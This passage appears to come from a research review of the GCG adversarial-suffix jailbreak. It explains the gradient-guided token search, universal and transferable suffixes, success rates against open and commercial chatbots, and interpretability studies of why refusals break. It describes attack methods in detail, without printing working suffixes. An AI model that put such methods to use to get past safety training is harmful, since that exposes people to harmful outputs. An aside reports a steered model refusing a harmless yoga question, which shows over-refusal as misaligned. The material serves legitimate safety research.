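Zou and colleagues used suffixes of 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of Llama 2's, there are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes. Even if the program changes only one token at a time, it has 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possible swaps at each step. The program can only measure a swap's exact effect by running the model on the new suffix, and 640,000 runs for one step would take far too long.

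GCG therefore starts with HotFlip's estimate. For each position $i$ in the suffix, the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector $e_i$ contains one number for every token in the vocabulary. If the suffix now has token $a$ at that position, the estimated effect of replacing it with token $b$ is

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}\approx\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial e_{i,b}}-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial e_{i,a}}$$

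One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for all 640,000 swaps. At each position, GCG keeps the 256 tokens with the most promising estimates, which leaves 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps. It draws 512 of these at random, runs the model on each resulting suffix and computes the exact loss. The suffix with the lowest loss becomes the starting point for the next step.

Over 500 steps, this comes to 256,000 exact evaluations, less than half the number needed to try every possible single-token swap once. The loss can rise from one step to the next because the published algorithm replaces the old suffix with the best of the 512 new ones, even if the old one was better.

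A small example with invented numbers shows why GCG checks the gradient's estimates. The suffix has two tokens, and the shortlist has two swaps for each position. The opening about the teapot initially has a probability of 0.10, which corresponds to a loss of 2.30.

| Swap | Loss estimated from the gradient | Exact loss | Probability of the opening |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Position 1, token A | 1.50 | 2.41 | 0.09 |
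| Position 1, token B | 2.05 | 2.10 | 0.12 |
| Position 2, token C | 1.75 | 1.61 | 0.20 |
| Position 2, token D | 2.20 | 2.25 | 0.11 |

A program that relied on the gradient alone would choose token A and make the opening less likely than before. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny move towards the new token, but a swap replaces the old token completely, and the loss can curve in between. GCG runs the model on all four suffixes and selects token C, the best option, which doubles the probability of the opening.

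AutoPrompt also computes exact losses, but it chooses a single position first. It would also have found token C if it had chosen position 2, but at position 1 it could have done no better than token B, with a probability of 0.12. GCG differs only in spreading its candidates over all the positions. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of evaluations per step, and they call the change "seemingly minor", but it had a large effect on their results.

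### One suffix for many requests

So far, the search has produced a suffix for one request on one model. To find a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues took 25 harmful requests, gave each its own agreeable opening and looked for a single suffix $p$ that lowered the total loss:

$$\min_{p}\;\sum_{m}\sum_{j=1}^{25}\mathcal{L}_{m}^{(j)}\!\left(x^{(j)}\,\|\,p\right)$$

In this formula, $x^{(j)}\,\|\,p$ is request $j$ followed by the suffix, and $m$ runs over the models in the search. The steps are the same as before, except that the program adds up the gradients to make its shortlists and adds up the losses to choose the best candidate. It limits the size of each gradient before adding it to the total, so one request can't dominate the others.

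The program starts with the first of the 25 requests. Once it has a suffix that succeeds on that request, it adds the second and looks for a suffix that succeeds on both, and so on. Zou and colleagues found that this worked better than starting with all 25 at once. It also saves some computing early on, because the program evaluates each candidate suffix once for every request in use. With all 25 in use, 500 steps would take 6.4 million evaluations per model.

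Adding models to the search is simple if they share a tokenizer, because their gradients then refer to the same list of tokens. Zou and colleagues used two sizes of Vicuna, with 7 and 13 billion weights, and for one suffix they added two sizes of Guanaco, another open chatbot. They hoped a suffix that worked on several models would depend less on the quirks of any one.

In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out a drawback of the summed loss. When a suffix already works on a request, the loss for that request usually stays above zero, because the model could still be more certain of the exact opening. The search can therefore keep lowering the loss on easy requests, where there is nothing left to gain, and do too little to lower it on hard ones.

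### AdvBench and the results on open models

Zou and colleagues built a test set, AdvBench, in two parts. The first has 500 harmful strings, 16 tokens long on average, and an attack succeeds only if the model outputs the exact string. The second has 500 harmful requests, and an attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply. A version of Vicuna without safety training generated most of the material from a few examples the researchers had written.

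Generating requests this way led to repetition. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) note in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* that 25 of the requests contain the word "bomb". Zou and colleagues tested suffixes on requests that the search had not used, but some of these were probably similar to requests it had used.

They compared GCG with AutoPrompt, GBDA and PEZ. The last two search over continuous values instead of tokens and have to convert the result back into text. They tested the methods on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, the smallest chat model in Meta's Llama 2 family. Each cell gives the success rate in percent on Vicuna, then on Llama 2.

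| Method | Exact string | Separate suffix for each request | One suffix, 100 held-out requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GBDA | 0 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 6 / 0 |
| PEZ | 0 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 3 / 1 |
| AutoPrompt | 25 / 3 | 95 / 45 | 98 / 35 |
| GCG | 88 / 57 | 99 / 56 | 98 / 84 |

The universal suffixes found by GCG and AutoPrompt, the two best methods, each worked on 98 percent of held-out requests to Vicuna, which was too easy a target to separate them. On Llama 2, GCG's suffix worked on 84 percent and AutoPrompt's on 35 percent. GCG also did better than AutoPrompt at making a model output an exact string. This test is much stricter, because a model can comply with a request in many ways but can output a given string in only one. GCG produced the exact string 88 percent of the time on Vicuna and 57 percent on Llama 2.

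On Llama 2, a separate suffix for each request worked 56 percent of the time, but one suffix shared by 25 requests worked on 88 percent of those requests and 84 percent of new ones. This is odd, because it should be easier to find a suffix that works on one request than one that works on many. Zou and colleagues do not explain the result. The 84 percent comes from a single suffix, so it may be partly luck, and repeating the search might have given a rather different figure.

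### Results on commercial models

Zou and colleagues next tested four suffixes on commercial chatbots, using 388 harmful requests that had not been part of the search. Two suffixes came from Vicuna alone, one came from Vicuna and Guanaco together, and the fourth was the other three joined together. The table gives the percentage of requests on which each attack worked.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
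|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Three suffixes joined | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| At least one of the four works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

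People usually quote figures from the bottom row, which Zou and colleagues call the ensemble. For each request, they tried all four suffixes in turn until one worked, and counted a failure only if none did. An attacker can do the same, so this is a fair measure of the danger, but it doesn't measure how universal any one suffix is. On GPT-4, the best single suffix worked on 34.5 percent of requests, compared with 46.9 percent for the ensemble.

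The scoring for PaLM 2 was even more lenient. Zou and colleagues ran Google's model with settings that gave varied replies, looked at eight replies for each suffix, and counted a success if any of them complied. With four suffixes, that allowed up to 32 replies per request. They ran the GPT and Claude models with settings meant to give the same reply every time.

Some figures in the paper's text differ from those in its table. One passage gives success rates of 87.9 percent for GPT-3.5 and 53.6 percent for GPT-4, while the introduction gives "up to 84%" for the two together. The table is the better source because it includes the number of requests and separates the methods. It shows that even the ensemble worked on fewer than half of the requests with GPT-4.

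Still, a suffix found using two small open models raised the success rate on GPT-4, which the search had never had access to, from 8.0 to 34.5 percent. Telling GPT-4 how to begin its answer raised it only to 13.1 percent. Transfer varied a great deal between targets. Adding Guanaco to the search raised the rate on Claude 1 from 2.6 to 37.6 percent but lowered it on GPT-4, and almost nothing worked on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suspected that a filter was blocking some prompts before they reached Claude, so the low figures may not be due to the model alone.

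Joining the suffixes made the attack more successful on GPT-3.5 but less successful on GPT-4. GPT-4 often failed to interpret the long string of junk and replied with a request for clarification, so the attack could fail without a refusal.

Running the search longer did not always make a suffix transfer better to other models. Zou and colleagues optimized a suffix on four open Vicuna and Guanaco models and tested it on commercial models at different stages of the search. Success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the search but declined during the second, even though the loss kept falling slowly. The suffix seemed to be overfitting to the four open models, so an attacker who can't test it on the target model can't tell when to stop the search.

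The suffix also left the request unchanged, so a person could still improve the result by rewording the request. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then worked with the suffixes attached.

All these results are for models from 2023. The GPT-4 in the table is the March version, and Claude 1 is Claude Instant, a small, fast model. Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the attack before publishing it, and expected the paper's examples to stop working soon. The table shows that automatic attacks could transfer to commercial chatbots, but its percentages can't be used to estimate how often they would succeed against current ones.

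### Attempts to repeat the result

Meade and colleagues repeated the search with the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco, and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. They made three suffixes for each combination, since a single suffix could be unusually strong or weak by chance. They subtracted the success rate without any suffix, so that harmful requests a model answers anyway would not count toward the attack's success.

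The suffixes transferred unevenly to other models. They had some effect on models such as Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat, but on average they had none on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B or one version of Starling-7B. Developers had trained these three on human or automated preferences, with RLHF or DPO. Models trained only to imitate good answers, such as Vicuna, were much easier to attack, even when they reliably refused harmful requests without a suffix.

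Suffixes often failed against preference-trained models, even when the search ran directly on those models. Three suffixes found on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. When the search used the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 together, two of the three resulting suffixes got no harmful answers from either model on AdvBench.

Meade and colleagues say that their results don't contradict those of Zou and colleagues. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4, which OpenAI may have changed in the meantime. They dispute that GCG suffixes transfer reliably. They stopped each search after at most 24 hours, so, as they acknowledge, they haven't ruled out that suffixes exist for the resistant models. Given the puzzles that Carlini and colleagues set, it would be rash to treat a failed search as proof of safety.

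Preference training also seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. Liu and colleagues tested GCG directly on another version of Starling, also preference-trained, and the attack succeeded on 81.2 percent of held-out requests. That figure may include requests that Starling would have answered without a suffix, which Meade and colleagues would have subtracted. Even so, Starling seems much less resistant than Llama 2, for which Liu and colleagues report a rate of 19.5 percent.

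Reported success rates on Llama 2 vary widely. Zou and colleagues reported 84 percent for a universal suffix on Llama-2-7B-Chat, while Liu and colleagues reported 19.5 percent and Xiao and colleagues 43.7 percent for a method and model with the same names. Zou and colleagues used AdvBench and their own judgement of what counts as compliance, which could account for part of their higher figure. But the other two papers both used requests and the classifier from HarmBench, and Xiao and colleagues' rate is still more than double that of Liu and colleagues.

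That difference is probably not due to chance, because Xiao and colleagues ran the search three times and the standard deviation between runs was only 1.2 percentage points. They also evaluated 128 candidates per step, compared with 512 for Zou and colleagues, so they did not get a higher rate than Liu and colleagues by using more than the standard amount of computing. Small set-up choices, such as the exact text around the request, may matter more than researchers usually admit, and a success rate for "GCG on Llama 2" means little without those details.

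### Cheaper and stronger searches

Much of the later work has aimed to reduce the computation the search needs. *Mask-GCG* (2025) lists several approaches, including a small draft model that screens candidates before the large model evaluates them, and a momentum term that carries over information from earlier steps. *Mask-GCG* itself removes tokens that contribute little to the suffix.

Others have raised the success rate without searching more. Liu and colleagues first looked for a suffix that produced only the first word of agreement, then used it as the starting point for the full search. With the same 500 steps in total, the success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 19.5 to 39.0 percent. Xiao and colleagues replaced one long search with several short ones and continued only the most promising. This raised their success rate on the same model from 43.7 to 78.7 percent and took less time.

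Both results suggest that ordinary GCG often gets stuck. It works on one suffix at a time and always takes the best available swap, so an early choice can lead it to a region where no single swap helps much. When a GCG run fails, a better suffix may still exist that the search could not reach.

Progress has been slower than you would expect from the number of new methods. *Claudini* (2026) compared 33 published search methods, using the same amount of computing for each, on making five open models output random ten-token sequences. Tricks that only work for jailbreaks don't help with this task. AutoPrompt's average loss was 9.24 and GCG's was 4.43. Only seven of the other methods had a lower loss than GCG, and the best of them reached 3.23. Tuning GCG's own settings lowered its loss to 3.26, almost matching the best method without tuning.

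*Claudini* also had AI agents write new search algorithms, starting from the published ones. The best algorithms written by Claude Opus 4.6 reached an average loss of 1.85. They mostly recombined existing ideas, and the researchers saw little in them that was fundamentally new. On Llama-2-7B, one of the five models, the best of these algorithms did no better than several older methods. The comparison did not measure anything specific to jailbreaks, so a method that scores badly could still be good at getting past refusals.

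These searches still need a model's weights. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) concluded that gradient-based attacks on language models were slow and unreliable and took a lot of compute, and that skilled people regularly did better. They recommended automatic searches that work with readable text and don't need gradients. Two of the researchers behind GCG co-wrote the paper, two years after introducing the method.

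Transfer to newer commercial models is as uneven as it was in 2023. Xiao and colleagues found that ordinary GCG suffixes from Llama 2 worked on 44.8 percent of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model from 2025, while their improved suffixes worked on 56.7 percent. The improved suffixes worked on 93.2 percent of requests to the open model Mistral-7B but on only 7.2 percent of requests to Gemma-7B, which is no larger. In tests on agents, Hofer and colleagues found that suffixes from a small Qwen model succeeded less than 2 percent of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

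A suffix that works on many requests may be easier to find than one that works on many models. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined more than 1,000 GCG suffixes for Google's Gemma 2, each optimized to work on a single request. Most of them also worked on more than 2 percent of the harmful requests in a wider test, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60 percent.

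## Why one suffix works on many requests and many models

A suffix that GCG has fitted to one request can also work on others. One likely reason is that models refuse very different requests in much the same way, so a string that stops one refusal can stop many. Researchers can check this on open models, whose internal workings they can measure and change.

A measurement can show only that something happens inside a model when a jailbreak succeeds. To find out whether it helps the jailbreak succeed, researchers have to intervene, for example by deleting a signal and checking whether the model still refuses.

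### The first few tokens of a refusal

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, which they call shallow safety alignment. Refusals do tend to start alike. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

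These openings strongly affect whether the rest of a reply is harmful. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the base model continue, the rate fell to 2.1 percent. For the base version of Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. In ordinary text, a refusal is seldom followed by compliance, and the models had learned this in pretraining. A developer can therefore make a model look safe just by making such openings likely.

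To see whether safety training had done this, Qi and colleagues fed harmful answers, written in advance, to each chat model and its base version. At every position $k$ they measured how far the two models' predictions differed:

$$D_k=\sum_{v}\pi_{\text{chat}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before token $k$, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The result is zero if the models agree on the probability of every token. For both Llama and Gemma, the result was much higher for the first few tokens of the answer than for later ones.

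This leaves a gap, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.0001 and changes nothing else. The whole answer becomes 5,000 times less likely, but once the first token is in place, the model is as likely to continue as it was before training. Anyone running an open model can write the opening themselves, which is called prefilling, and a suffix achieves the same thing indirectly.

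Ordinary training does little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example replies do not begin a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so the reward model has almost nothing to penalise.

Qi and colleagues tested the idea by adding the missing examples. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, often followed by the start of a harmful answer and then a refusal. They mixed in harmless requests to preserve the model's other behaviour. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

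| Attack | Original model | After the extra training |
|---|---:|---:|
| First 5 tokens prefilled | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| First 40 tokens prefilled | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG on AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| GCG on HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |

The training nearly stopped prefilling attacks from working but only halved GCG's success rate on HEx-PHI, so a suffix seems to do more than get the model to start complying.

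In a separate experiment, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, which raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 88.9 percent. When they used a training objective that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens of each answer close to their original values, the rate rose to only 4.6 percent.

Developers can reduce this shallowness without writing odd examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that presents the training examples in stages. Across three models, the staged version suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies about three times as much in total. The difference persisted between the 20th and 100th tokens, where suppression averaged 9.0 with the staged version and 3.3 with standard DPO. The models trained in stages also resisted prefilling better.

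### A direction for refusal

Other researchers have studied what a model does before it produces the first token of its reply. The model keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token of text and updates the list at every layer. Researchers can treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a direction may correspond to a concept.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and subtracted the average activations for the harmless ones from the average for the harmful ones. They did this at every layer and at each template marker after the request, then kept the difference $\mathbf{r}$ that best controlled refusal in a separate test. To delete it, they removed the part of every activation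 $\mathbf{x}$ that lies along it:

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{r}}\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x})$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is $\mathbf{r}$ scaled to length one. In two dimensions, if $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is $(1,0)$, the activation $(3,4)$ becomes $(0,4)$.

The researchers did this to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Deleting the direction made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. On HarmBench, deleting the direction from Qwen 7B worked on 79.2 percent of requests, about as well as running GCG separately on each one (79.5 percent). On Llama-2-7B it worked on 79.9 percent without a system prompt but only 22.6 percent with the default one, so refusal did not depend on the direction alone. Deleting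 the direction hardly changed scores on most general tests.

Probably the best evidence on why one suffix works across requests is that a single direction, computed once, affected refusals on many subjects. A suffix that weakens the signal along that direction should therefore also work on many subjects.

Arditi and colleagues found that a suffix weakened the refusal signal, though here they only took measurements, using one suffix and one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. On 128 harmful requests, the suffix reduced the signal to about the level for harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The suffix also affected the model's attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal signal normally drew on the request, but drew mainly on the suffix when it was attached. *Safety Alignment Should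 Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reports a similar correlation in Llama 2, where several kinds of jailbreak lowered the combined influence of the eight most important safety heads.

Later work has disputed that there is only one direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those over safety and those over unclear requests, and finds a different direction for each. But steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. Whether a universal suffix works depends less on how many directions there are than on whether different requests share them, and requests seem to share a good deal.

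### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues cautioned that their direction might represent harm or danger rather than refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to distinguish harmfulness from refusal by comparing two places in the input, the last token of the user's request and the last template marker before the reply. They had noticed that models refused far less when the markers after the request were missing.

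Models answer some harmful requests without any jailbreak. The activations for these requests resembled those for refused harmful requests at the last token of the request, but resembled those for answered harmless requests at the last marker. This correlation suggested that the activations reflect harm at the request's last token and the decision to refuse at the last marker. In Llama 2, the directions for harm and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

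To test this by intervention, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as making a cake, it replied "No". Adding the harm direction changed the reply to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not.

A reader of the researchers' blog post about the paper objected that "No" answers this question rather than refusing it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may just promote words that express refusal. If so, the unchanged "No" is weak evidence about whether the model's judgement of harm stayed the same. The switch to "Certainly" is stronger evidence, because a push towards refusal would not produce it.

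Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal while leaving the harm signal high. How common this is remains unsettled. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports that, in most models, successful jailbreaks significantly lowered the harm signal at the end of the request. One exception was a role-play script that lowered it less but still succeeded 96.88 percent of the time on Qwen 14B. Both results are correlations, and the two groups computed their directions differently.

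The signals also depend on where researchers look. *HARC* (2026) finds that the two directions differ most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, with a similar structure in five model families. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examines models partway through a harmful reply. The reply's tokens showed little sign of harm. But when the researchers inserted the markers that normally open an assistant's turn, a clear signal appeared at those markers, and it grew stronger as the reply went on.

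If models often internally represented the jailbreaks they answered as harmful, a detector that read this harm signal should catch many of them. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tests this on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B, using detectors that include Zhao and colleagues' own. On each model, Zhao's detector missed hundreds of persuasive harmful requests that the model answered, whichever of the two positions it read. Of 38 detectors, the only ones that beat the model's own refusals as a warning sign were tied to the decision to refuse. The harm and refusal signals may well be separable, but jailbroken models could represent the harm less often than Zhao's examples suggest.

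### Capturing attention just before the reply

GCG suffixes also have most of their effect at the template markers. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif traced this effect mainly in the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. In 1,000 successful jailbreaks, they blocked attention to the suffix from one part of the sequence at a time. Almost every attack failed when the final markers couldn't attend to the suffix, but only some failed when the reply's own tokens couldn't.

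The suffix seems to do more than get the reply started. When Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the experiment with an agreeable opening already in place, blocking the same path still made more than 60 percent of the attacks fail for most suffixes. This could explain why deeper safety training stopped prefilling more completely than it stopped GCG.

The researchers also ran the intervention in reverse, using 300 pairs, each with a failed and a successful attack on the same request. They took what attention had added at the markers in the successful attack and copied it into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, even though their prompts had not changed.

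To compare suffixes, the researchers measured how much of the information that attention adds at the last marker comes from the suffix. In a given layer, let $Y$ be the total that attention adds there and $y_i$ the part that comes from token $i$. The suffix's share is

$$D_{\text{suffix}}=\frac{\left\langle\sum_{i\in\text{suffix}}y_i,\;Y\right\rangle}{\lVert Y\rVert^{2}}$$

The shares of all the tokens add up to one. If $Y$ were $(10,0)$ and the suffix contributed $(9,2)$, the suffix's share would be 0.9. In some layers of Gemma 2, GCG suffixes had a share close to one, leaving the request's share close to zero. Their average share was more than 1.5 times that of any other kind of suffix in the test, including handwritten jailbreaks.

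Suffixes that worked on a larger proportion of requests tended to have a larger share in layer 20. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.55, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The pattern held even when the researchers measured the share only on failed attacks, so it was not just a by-product of success. The correlation is only moderate, though, so other properties of a suffix must matter too.

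Interventions on three models support the link. Ben-Tov and colleagues added a term to GCG's loss that rewards attention to the suffix, but still optimized each suffix on a single request. The table shows the average percentage of requests on which these suffixes worked. The last two columns come from a different test, which used a set of GCG attacks chosen to succeed about 60 percent of the time. In that test, the researchers weakened the strongest one percent of attention links from the user's text to the markers to a tenth of their original strength.

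| Model | Ordinary GCG | GCG with the attention term | Chosen attacks | Chosen attacks with links weakened |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.2 | 20.9 | 60.0 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1 | 9.5 | 60.0 | 23.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 35.1 | 38.6 | 60.0 | 16.3 |

A suffix that crowds out the request at the markers does not need to be tailored to that request, which would explain why it also works on other requests. The reply can stay on topic, presumably because its later tokens can still draw on the request directly. Attention share is probably not the whole explanation, because it measures only how much a suffix contributes. The researchers did not determine which directions in the activations those contributions strengthen.

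### Heads for safety and heads for continuation

*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looks for competition between safety and fluency in individual attention heads, using a simple attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A phrase that invites the model to continue has little effect inside the user's turn, but moving it after the marker that ends the turn makes the model much more likely to comply.

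To find the heads involved, the researchers copied the activations of one head at a time from a jailbroken run into a run in which the model refused, and measured how much the predictions changed. They then set the most influential heads to zero. They called a head a safety head if the attack succeeded more often without it, and a continuation head if the attack succeeded less often. Finally, they multiplied the heads' outputs by five. The table gives attack success rates in percent for Llama 2 on three sets of harmful requests.

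| Requests | Unchanged | Three safety heads strengthened | Three continuation heads strengthened |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AdvBench | 16.0 | 4.4 | 64.2 |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0 | 16.0 | 63.0 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0 | 16.0 | 92.0 |

The changes are large and come from a few heads. Some of the pattern follows from the method, since the researchers had sorted the heads by their effect on this same attack. However, when they steered Llama 2 by strengthening one group of heads relative to the other, the attack's success rate on JailbreakBench fell from 26 to 11 percent, while in a control with randomly chosen heads it fell only to 24 percent. They also cut replies off at 32 tokens, so the results mostly show how a reply starts.

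The safety heads had different functions in Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5. Deng and colleagues tested them with a reversed question like the one Zhao and colleagues used. Setting Llama 2's safety heads to zero cut the share of harmful requests it recognised from 89.0 to 51.5 percent. Setting them to zero in Qwen 2.5 made no difference, but making them five times as strong cut the share from 97.1 to 44.6 percent, apparently because the model began refusing to answer the question. A suffix that disabled such heads would therefore disrupt recognition of harm in Llama 2 and refusal in Qwen 2.5.

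### Why suffixes transfer, and why they often don't

A shared refusal mechanism within one model helps explain why a suffix works on many requests. For the suffix to work on another model, the two models have to be alike in some relevant way. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, a 2023 paper, suggested that a meaningless trigger sits close to meaningful harmful text in a model's internal representation, but it left transfer between models as an open problem. Zou and colleagues suggested that Vicuna might share weaknesses with ChatGPT because its developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. That would fit their results, in which the attacks succeeded more often on OpenAI's models than on Claude 2.

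Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested the general idea on 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, sampled ten replies from each model to each resulting prompt, and scored the replies on how harmful and helpful they were. A prompt's strength on a model was the average score of its ten replies. The prompt counted as successful if its best reply got at least half the maximum score.

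They measured similarity with 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in one model, did the same in the other model, and compared the two lists. If the lists shared 50 prompts, the overlap would be 50 out of 150 different prompts, or 0.33. Using harmless prompts kept the models' refusal behaviour out of the measure.

The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Prompt strength also predicted success well for some dissimilar pairs, but it never predicted poorly for highly similar ones. Because these results are correlations, Angell and colleagues then made models more alike to test whether transfer would improve. They trained a student model on another model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and included the student's own refusals in the training data so that it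 would keep refusing. When Qwen-2.5-14B was trained on Gemma-2-27B's answers, the similarity between the two rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Transfer from student to teacher improved in this pair and in the two others they tried.

The fixed set of prompts and the teacher had not changed, so training had only made the student a better guide to which prompts would work on the teacher. The researchers therefore also used GCG to build new suffixes on the trained students, and these worked on the teachers more often than suffixes built on the same students before training. This is close to what happened with Vicuna and ChatGPT, and it makes the suggestion by Zou and colleagues much more plausible. It does not prove that similarity itself was responsible, because the training may have changed other things. Similarity rose early and then levelled off, and transfer did not follow the same curve.

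Meade and colleagues found failures that are harder to explain. Suffixes built on Llama-2-7B-Chat did not work on Llama-2-13B-Chat, or vice versa, even though the models are from the same family. They also trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on the chat version's answers. The resulting model refused almost as reliably as the chat version, giving harmful answers to 0.2 percent of test requests, but GCG broke it within the first few steps, while the chat version resisted for much longer.

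Part of the disagreement can be explained if transfer requires a strong attack as well as a similar model. The suffixes developed on Llama-2-13B-Chat barely worked even on that model, so they were unlikely to work on others. But weak attacks can't explain why suffixes that worked well on Vicuna still failed on Gemma-7B. Those two models may represent text too differently for the suffixes to transfer, but Meade and colleagues did not measure this.

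The two papers also measured different things. Angell and colleagues asked whether the prompts that worked on one model were also the most likely to work on another. This can be true even if very few prompts work on the second model. They also gave each prompt ten tries and included many jailbreaks written by people. Meade and colleagues used only GCG suffixes, took one reply per request and subtracted the requests that the model would have answered anyway. Their method will therefore measure much less transfer.

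Liu and colleagues offer another way to reconcile the results. They ran the first stage of their search, for the opening word alone, on Mistral and the second stage on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The final suffix worked on 28.9 percent of test requests, compared with 19.5 percent for ordinary GCG on Llama 2. A suffix built on several models and used on Llama 2 without further search worked on 15.9 percent. So some of what a search finds on one model seems useful on another, but it may need adjusting to the new model.

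By contrast, Meade and colleagues found in the same work that suffixes transferred fairly reliably between requests. When a suffix worked on a model trained only to imitate good answers, it usually worked on new requests too, including requests on subjects the search had not covered. Within one model, a suffix acts on the same refusal mechanism each time, but another model may have a different mechanism. Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, for example, have different safety heads.

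### The two hypotheses after 2023

Wei and colleagues had only chatbots' behaviour as evidence for competing objectives. Deng and colleagues have since found attention heads that push towards continuing and others that push towards refusing, and could change which side prevailed by altering a few of them. The prefilling results also explain why a forced opening works so well, since safety training had done little to change what follows it. Together, these findings support the competing-objectives hypothesis for attacks that work through the opening of a reply. Deng and colleagues did not test adversarial suffixes, so it is still a guess that the same heads compete there.

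Mismatched generalization now seems to involve more than unusual inputs. A model can continue a harmful answer from any point, but standard safety training shows it examples of refusing only at the start. Even when the input is plain English, the model may be in a situation that its safety training did not cover. This also makes the hypotheses harder to separate, because a forced opening both makes fluency conflict with safety and takes the model outside its safety training.

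A model's recognition of harm is separate from its refusal, so a jailbreak may interfere with either one. An encoded request may get through because the model never recognises it as harmful, while another jailbreak may leave that recognition intact but prevent the refusal. More training on disguised requests might help with the first kind of jailbreak but do little for the second.

Angell and colleagues argue that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not just a failure of safety training to generalize. Their experiments don't settle this, because two models with similar representations could also have similar gaps in their safety training. A jailbreak would then transfer between them for the reason Wei and colleagues gave.

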